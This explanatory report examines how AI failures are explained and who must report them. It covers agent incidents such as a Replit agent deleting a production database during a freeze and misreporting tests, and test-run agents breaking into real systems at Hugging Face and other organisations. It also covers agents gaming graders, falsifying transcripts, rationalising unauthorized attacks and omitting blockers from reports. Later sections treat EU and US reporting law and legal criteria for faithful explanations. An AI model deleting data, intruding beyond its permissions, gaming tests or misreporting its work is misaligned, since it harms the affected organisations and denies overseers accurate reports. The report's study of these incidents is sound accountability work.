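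The public evidence suggests that the agent was guessing rather than lying. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad's statement that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The Stack found that Replit's public instructions already stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. The agent apparently assumed something that is often true of deleted databases and stated it as fact. Lemkin also complained that the agent invented data and misreported the result of a software test. This might be closer to lying, because the agent could have had the real result in front of it, but the published messages don't settle the question.

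Lemkin's questions probably influenced the answers too. One question already stated that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, so the agent only had to agree. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked for a grovelling apology letter. Language models tend to go along with whoever is questioning them, and "I panicked" is what a remorseful employee might write.

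A later case followed the same pattern. In a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a company founder describes how a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a live database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Anyone can check that list against the agent's instructions, but it does not show that the agent considered the rules before it acted, since it could have written the same list by rereading them afterwards.

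An investigator can use an AI agent's account of its own failure as a source of leads. If the agent says "My queries returned nothing," the investigator can look for those queries in the log, and can also trace any command the agent admits running. The agent's claims about the damage, or about what is still recoverable, need a direct test before anyone relies on them.

### Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 incidents

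In the summer of 2026, two leading developers had to explain much more serious conduct by their own agents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

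Anthropic mainly blames the test set-up. Claude was instructed to break into fictional targets and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend).

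Claude's transcripts, which include its written reasoning, fit this explanation better in some runs than in others. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Another noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but continued.

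Anthropic's two descriptions of those four runs don't quite match. In its account of the incident, Anthropic reported that in two of the runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its later analysis, it gave this as the reason whenever a model recognised a real system and kept going, but the published account contains no sign of such reasoning in the other two runs. Those two runs matter because a knowing attack on a real company is harder to blame on a faulty set-up, and Anthropic, which sells the model, has an interest in the milder explanation.

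The two victims that Anthropic had reached could not correct the account because they had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the models. It could test Anthropic's explanation by truthfully telling the models that they had internet access and seeing whether they stayed away from real systems.

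### OpenAI's explanation and what outsiders could check

OpenAI learned of its agents' intrusion about a week after it happened. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer. In late July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with the little that OpenAI had published. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives several causes:

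| Cause | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Training had rewarded some cheating | Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved |
| Agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible | 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Agents communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals | Their messages and written reasoning |
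| The tests ran without the safeguards that public models have | With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
| Staff did not act on early warnings | One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May |

The evidence about safeguards is the strongest, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured what the model did. The evidence about training is a correlation, and OpenAI writes only that rewarded cheating "may have contributed". OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the intrusion. But OpenAI improved this monitoring with the incident in mind, so this is weak evidence of how well it would catch other kinds of misconduct.

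Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), analyses about 1,300 transcripts and finds that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was graded. OpenAI's summary mentions the grading but calls attempts to look up solutions a "primary driver" of the incident, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents were stealing answers.

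METR had unusually good access, but it was still limited. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR reports no important unexplained removals. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report. METR also says it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though it stands by its conclusions.

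Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the agents departed from their task or whether different wording might have prevented the attack.

### The European and American inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's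 sources. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The Commission might argue instead that the companies failed to assess the risks properly.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could examine the agents' actions and whether the companies' safety claims to customers were true.

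### Training models to confess

Companies would learn of such conduct sooner if agents reported it themselves. OpenAI researchers tried to train a model to do this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025). After GPT-5 Thinking had answered, they sent it a further message to ask for a confession. The model had to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, state whether it had followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.

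During training, another language model graded the confession only for honesty, and the grade did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn more by admitting that it had cheated. In one test, the model had to write code that ran impossibly fast. It tampered with the timer and then admitted this in its confession.

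Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misconduct it failed to admit is higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit more than a fifth of its misconduct.

The method also depends on the grader, which may reward a confident denial if it can't tell that the model has cheated. This kind of confession covers which rules the model broke but doesn't explain why it broke them. The Replit agent admitted its violations without special training. A trained confession would have been more useful to Lemkin if it had included the fact that the agent had not checked whether a rollback was possible.

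Newer models may still leave out important facts. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

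Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales from three files and can't find one of them. It adds up the other two and reports the result without mentioning the missing file. The figures from those two files may be correct, but the total is wrong, and the reader has no reason to suspect that a file is missing. Software could catch many such cases by checking whether the agent's report mentions each failed step in its log.

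### What the law requires developers to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes only passwords and test data might not qualify.

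A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a root cause analysis. The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. That is the clearest legal requirement for a truthful account here, but it applies only after the Commission has made such a request.

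The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. This duty, like the other postponed rules for high-risk systems, starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. That duty and the right to an explanation in Article 86 are not postponed, but they will probably have little effect until the postponed rules start. An ordinary coding agent like Replit's would usually not be high-risk.

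California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's incident might fit the deception criterion, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic's incidents fit less well, because its report describes no attempt to deceive the company.

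A report under SB 53 must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It need not explain why the model acted as it did. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false explanation of an incident would break this rule only if it concerned catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

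### What logs leave out

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. In the Replit case, a full log would contain timestamped records of Lemkin's instructions, the database queries, their empty results and the command that deleted the data. It would show that the deletion followed the empty results, but not that the empty results caused it. The agent might have deleted the data anyway because of something earlier in the conversation.

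An agent's written reasoning can rule out some explanations of a failure. It is better evidence than a confession because the agent wrote it before it acted and before anyone accused it. One OpenAI agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about attacking Hugging Face and then argued for going ahead, so it is implausible that the agent never considered whether it had permission. But the laboratory tests found that reasoning can omit what actually influenced a model. The falsified transcripts show that records can also be altered, so companies should keep logs where the agent can't change them.

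*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators also need documentation of the system, access to it and information about its tools, and that they may have to reconstruct an incident. For the Replit agent, they would restore the conversation and database to their state just before the deletion, then run the model repeatedly with and without the empty results, as a lender could do with an applicant's file. If the agent deleted the data far more often when the empty results were included, they were very probably a cause, whether or not "panicked" is the right word.

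Replit now saves much of what an investigator would need. Its documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, describes snapshots that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases. An investigator would also need the exact version of the model, just as a car crash investigator needs the exact version of the car's software. Neither the AI Act's logging rules nor SB 53 expressly requires anyone to keep that version of the model.

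## Criteria proposed for explanations that carry consequences

Laws require "principal reasons" or "meaningful information" but rarely specify how accurate an explanation must be or what the recipient should be able to do with it. Researchers and public bodies have proposed more general criteria. A single invented case can help compare them.

Tomas has multiple sclerosis and had to give up his warehouse job. He claims a disability benefit that the law grants to people who cannot work reliably. The benefits agency uses a neural network to estimate, from his form and medical records, the chance that he qualifies. The agency approves claims when the estimate is 50% or above. The estimate for Tomas is 40%, and nobody reviews it. The agency writes: "We have refused your claim because you can walk 200 metres and had only one hospital appointment last year."

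### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposes four principles. A system should provide evidence or reasons for its results ("explanation"), and individual users should be able to understand the explanation ("meaningful"). The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the result ("explanation accuracy"). The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output ("knowledge limits").

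The agency's letter gives reasons, and Tomas can understand them. But if the network actually relied mostly on his age, the letter is inaccurate.

Knowledge limits could matter even more to him. The symptoms of multiple sclerosis often come and go. If the agency trained the network on very few people with such conditions, it should have sent his claim to a person, and an accurate account of the calculation would not make up for failing to do so. The 40% figure doesn't reveal this problem, because it could reflect thousands of similar claimants, of whom 40% were eligible, or be little more than a guess.

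### The story people read into an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021) that an explanation must match the system it explains, and that the causal story people read into the explanation must also be true.

Their main example was software that explains a decision by highlighting words in a text. Suppose the agency's system has a selector, which reads Tomas's whole medical file and picks out a few phrases, and a predictor, which decides the claim from those phrases alone. The agency sends him the phrases "walks 200 metres" and "one appointment". This explanation is literally accurate, because the predictor received no other information.

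If developers train the selector and the predictor together, the selector can end up making the decision. It might pick phrases about walking whenever it detects a gap in treatment, and the predictor might learn to refuse the claim when it receives those phrases. Tomas will probably assume that the selector summarised his file fairly and that the decision came afterwards. He could then get a specialist's letter about his walking without improving his chances, because the gap in treatment had decided the claim.

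Jacovi and Goldberg proposed a different order, in which the system decides first, then selects phrases that support the decision, and then checks that those phrases alone lead to the same result. The agency could truthfully present such phrases as support for the refusal, though not as a summary of the file. Their criterion also requires evidence of how readers interpret the explanation, which tests on the model can't provide.

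### Types of explanation and legal requirements

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, starts from what people may want to know. Its guidance distinguishes information about the outcome of a particular decision from information about the process by which an organisation designed and runs its system. The six types of explanation could give Tomas the following:

| Type | Example for Tomas |
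|---|---|
| Rationale | Walking distance and hospital appointments lowered his estimate most |
| Data | The hospital supplied the number of appointments |
| Responsibility | How to reach the team that reviews refusals |
| Fairness | Whether people with similar limitations but other diagnoses got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How often the network wrongly refused eligible people in tests |
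| Impact | How the agency monitors what refusals do to claimants |

The last three rows contain information that no feature attribution could provide. But the ICO does not expect organisations to give every person all six types. An agency could therefore send Tomas several pages about its testing and governance without telling him anything about his own claim that he could dispute.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, start from the law instead. They list 17 properties that an explanation or the process around it can have, and work out which ones different areas of European law require:

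| | Company directors relying on AI advice | People affected by a decision | Developers responsible for a product's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check whether the advice is plausible | Understand the decision and object to it | Find faults in the model |
| Completeness | Needed, as far as the reader can follow | Needed, as far as the reader can follow | Not needed if the explanation exposes the fault |
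| Recommended explanation | Feature attributions or similar | Counterfactuals together with feature attributions or similar | Interpretable models, or explanations of the whole model |

All three columns require faithfulness, which Fresz and colleagues consider the hardest property to achieve. They would accept agreement between several explanation methods as a substitute, but they acknowledge that methods can agree and still be wrong. Bordt and colleagues found clear differences between four common tools, and no established way exists to resolve such disagreements.

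Their analysis concerns private parties, but the GDPR also applies to public bodies such as Tomas's agency. He should get estimates of how certain both the refusal and its explanation are, although detailed figures could help outsiders discover whose records the agency used for training. They also suggest he might be able to object to the explanation itself, which would let him challenge a false reason without first proving that he is entitled to the benefit.

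### Why an odd explanation may not overturn a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what someone needs to have a decision reversed. It contrasts contestability with recourse, which means advice on how to get a different result. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. It would be absurd for Tomas, who might qualify if he could walk only 100 metres but cannot reasonably try to become more ill.

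They hold decision makers to their own standards, which a refusal can violate in two ways. The agency may be wrong about Tomas, because he really can't work reliably. Or it may have misjudged the evidence, because his true answers to its questions imply at least a 50% chance that he is eligible. The agency can make the first error without the second. If 40 of every 100 people with the same answers are eligible, the correct estimate for each is 40%, so the agency refuses all 100, including the 40 who are eligible.

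According to Freiesleben and colleagues, common explanations show at most that a model makes mistakes somewhere near the case. Suppose a counterfactual shows that Tomas would have qualified if he could walk only 190 metres instead of 200. If ten metres should make no difference, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval at 190 metres, in which case his refusal is correct.

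LIME gives even weaker grounds. It might indicate that, for people like Tomas, being able to walk further raises the network's estimate of the chance that they can't work. If walking further never actually raises that chance, and LIME's formula fits the network closely, some estimates for similar people must be inaccurate. Tomas's own estimate could still be right, or it could be two percentage points too low and still far below 50%. The paper finds a similar limit for Anchors, a tool that looks for short conditions under which the model's decision hardly ever changes. The reader's intuition may also be mistaken, since a small difference can justify treating people differently, as when one loan applicant is 17 and another is 18.

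### Three kinds of evidence that could

The first kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. The agency could have trained many networks that are about equally accurate overall but differ on individual claims, because training involves arbitrary choices such as random starting values. Suppose it trains 100 networks by the same procedure, and 60 refuse Tomas while 40 approve him. Only one decision can be correct given his answers, so 60 networks are wrong if he should be approved and 40 are wrong if he should be refused. A network chosen at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of deciding his claim incorrectly, provided that his data are accurate and the agency has no good reason to prefer the network it used.

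The 40 networks that approve his claim are a weaker ground for reversal than they may seem, because they are the ones in error if refusal is correct. The split shows that an arbitrary choice helped to decide his claim. This seems a good reason to have a person examine it, but not to award the benefit automatically. Agreement among all 100 networks would not prove that the refusal was correct either, since they could share a fault from their training data.

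Tomas has a much stronger case if the agency's data about him are wrong. Suppose he had six hospital appointments, five of them at a second hospital whose records never reached the agency. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see their own data and to run the model on a limited number of corrected versions. If the estimate rises to 58% with six appointments, the agency could not keep refusing him without doubting its own network.

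In this case, an ordinary explanation can also serve as evidence. "With six appointments, you would have been approved" is a counterfactual explanation, but if Tomas proves that he had six, it becomes a ground for reversal. The letter's mention of appointments also helped him, because he might not otherwise have known what to check.

He could also present evidence that the network never considered. Suppose the form has no question about how symptoms vary, and his occupational therapist reports that he can work on only two days out of five. Take 100 claimants who gave the same answers as Tomas, 40 of whom are eligible:

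| Therapist's report | Claimants | Eligible | Mistakes without the reports | Mistakes with the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms vary a lot | 50 | 35 | 35 wrongly refused | 15 wrongly approved |
| Symptoms are steady | 50 | 5 | 5 wrongly refused | 5 wrongly refused |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

With the reports, the agency would approve everyone whose symptoms vary a lot, because 70% of them are eligible, and it would make half as many mistakes. The paper gives a general proof that more evidence does not increase mistakes on average, provided the predictions are the best possible. In practice, the agency has no network trained on therapists' reports, so Tomas would have to argue for how much his report should count, and the two sides would negotiate.

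Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. The argument is strongest for additional evidence, which the right to express a view seems to cover, and for incorrect inputs, which people can have corrected. It is weaker for disagreement among models. In the SCHUFA cases, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound a score is, and a count of disagreeing models looks like that kind of information.

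The proposal would also be expensive, since the agency would have to train many models and answer many queries. The paper responds that a right to contest means little without such access, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. But the paper assumes that both sides want the correct result, which may not be true of an agency under pressure to cut spending. It also sets discrimination aside. If past officials undervalued a certain illness, all 100 networks could reproduce that bias, and their outputs would match.

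### Interpretable models and the replies to Rudin

Rudin would have the agency replace its network with an interpretable model, such as a table that assigns points to each answer. Tomas could then add up his score and see exactly how much the missing appointments had counted against him, without having to trust a post-hoc explanation.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses several objections to this position. Opaque models may find useful patterns that simple ones miss, interpretable models can cost more to develop, and a strict rule might exclude language models altogether because they depend on very large networks. The possible loss of accuracy is the most serious objection, though Rudin's evidence suggests that it is often small for well-organised tables of records. It could be larger for claims like Tomas's if the important facts are in doctors'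 letters.

A less accurate system can still be the better choice, because what matters is how many mistakes remain after appeals. Suppose the network makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims and the points table makes 100. If claimants can get only 5 of the network's mistakes corrected but 30 of the table's, the network leaves 75 mistakes and the table leaves 70. These figures are invented, but Metikoš and van Domselaar make a similar point about courts, that people who can effectively contest a system may improve its results.

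An interpretable model still has to be readable to the person affected. Logistic regression, a common statistical method, counts as interpretable, but Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that following it takes some expertise. Interpretable models also don't solve every problem that Freiesleben and his co-authors raise. Two equally accurate points tables could give Tomas different results, and neither would include his therapist's report unless someone added a question about it.

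### Justification in place of explanation

Górski's main objection is that technical explanations describe how a system reached a conclusion, while consumers need to know how the conclusion is justified. He borrows this distinction from the philosophy of science. A judge has to state the facts and the law and show how they lead to the verdict, but nobody expects a description of the neurons that fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

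He uses credit scoring as his example, but the argument may be even stronger for public benefits. From a list of attributions, Tomas could learn that walking distance accounted for 6 of the 10 points by which he fell short. A justification would have to explain how walking 200 metres bears on the legal condition, that he cannot work reliably. Tomas could then answer that walking 200 metres once on a good day is no evidence that he can work five days a week. Even a perfectly faithful attribution might not reveal that gap in the agency's reasoning.

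But a sound justification can conceal a faulty system. If the network refused Tomas because of his age, the agency might later find sound medical reasons for the refusal. A tribunal that saw only those reasons could uphold it, and the network would keep refusing other people because of their age. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, with added logical rules to reduce errors. This could make the problem worse, because the models in Veldanda's experiment justified whichever decision they were given.

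Despite its title, the paper argues for a broad right that includes both a legal justification and a technical explanation. That position is easier to defend than replacing one with the other. The agency should have to show that its reasons are lawful, and someone should be able to check that the network's output was based on those reasons.

### Whether fair procedure requires faithfulness

People disagree about faithfulness partly because they disagree about why anyone should be able to contest a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare four theories of procedural justice, applied to judges who use AI:

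| Theory | Why people should be able to contest decisions | Whether explanations must be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | To reduce the combined cost of mistakes and procedures | Only if the benefit is worth the cost |
| Ronald Dworkin's rights-based theory | To protect their right to a correct decision | Generally yes, unless faithfulness makes decisions less accurate |
| Dignitarian | To take part as rational people | No, a reasonable approximation can be enough |
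| Relational | To have a voice and be treated as equals | Not necessarily |

Defenders of approximations point out that human reasons aren't always faithful either, so they consider it a double standard to demand more of software. A judge's mood or upbringing may influence a verdict without appearing in it, and the parties still argue about the stated reasons. NIST researchers also used human explanations as a baseline. In a draft of the four principles, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) assessed how well people's own explanations meet them.

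Fresz and colleagues reply that the law does not require equal treatment of humans and machines. If software can provide better explanations than people can, they see no reason not to demand them. Officials and networks also differ in practice, because an official who gives a reason can be held to it in the next case, whereas an approximate explanation of a network does not limit what the network does next. If Tomas proves that his walking distance is irrelevant, an official should stop using it against other claimants. The network will change only if someone identifies what actually produced the result and corrects it.

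Metikoš and van Domselaar favour the relational theory because it takes account of how little money, time and expertise many people have. But they also require explanations to be faithful, since otherwise they could become "procedural sedatives" that make people feel fairly treated while the errors continue. The Dublin experiment partly supports this worry, because people who read an explanation of an imagined court ruling were less inclined to appeal. Tomas might appreciate a respectful letter, but he could lose his benefit if it left out the missing appointments.

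### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The AI Act classes software that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so Tomas could eventually use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The article does not specify which explanation method the agency should use. Research has been of limited help with this choice because most of it, as Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) observe, focuses on technical measures instead of legal compliance.

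Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten common methods. They interpret Article 86 as requiring explanations that cite only factors that mattered, leave out none that did, stay stable under small changes to the input and are short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is a partial requirement and counts half. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on these properties, divided the ratings by 5 and averaged them within three categories. The final score is the average of the categories:

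| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which produces if-then rules guided by Shapley values | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ratings are judgments based on published research, not new tests. The researchers asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and then revised all of them. They state that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking held when they changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that check.

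SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness applies to exact Shapley values, and approximations may do worse. Even exact values depend on the choice of reference person. They can also omit the most useful correction, as the Wells Fargo procedure did in Shanklin and colleagues' example.

Averaging also lets a strength in one category make up for a serious weakness in another. Anchors got the lowest possible rating for stability, so the agency might run it twice and get two different reasons for refusing Tomas. It still came second because its explanations are very short. Ranking the nine methods eligible for Article 86 by their weakest category would drop Anchors to seventh. That seems better when the law requires every category, since a short explanation does little for Tomas if the reasons change each time the agency runs the software.
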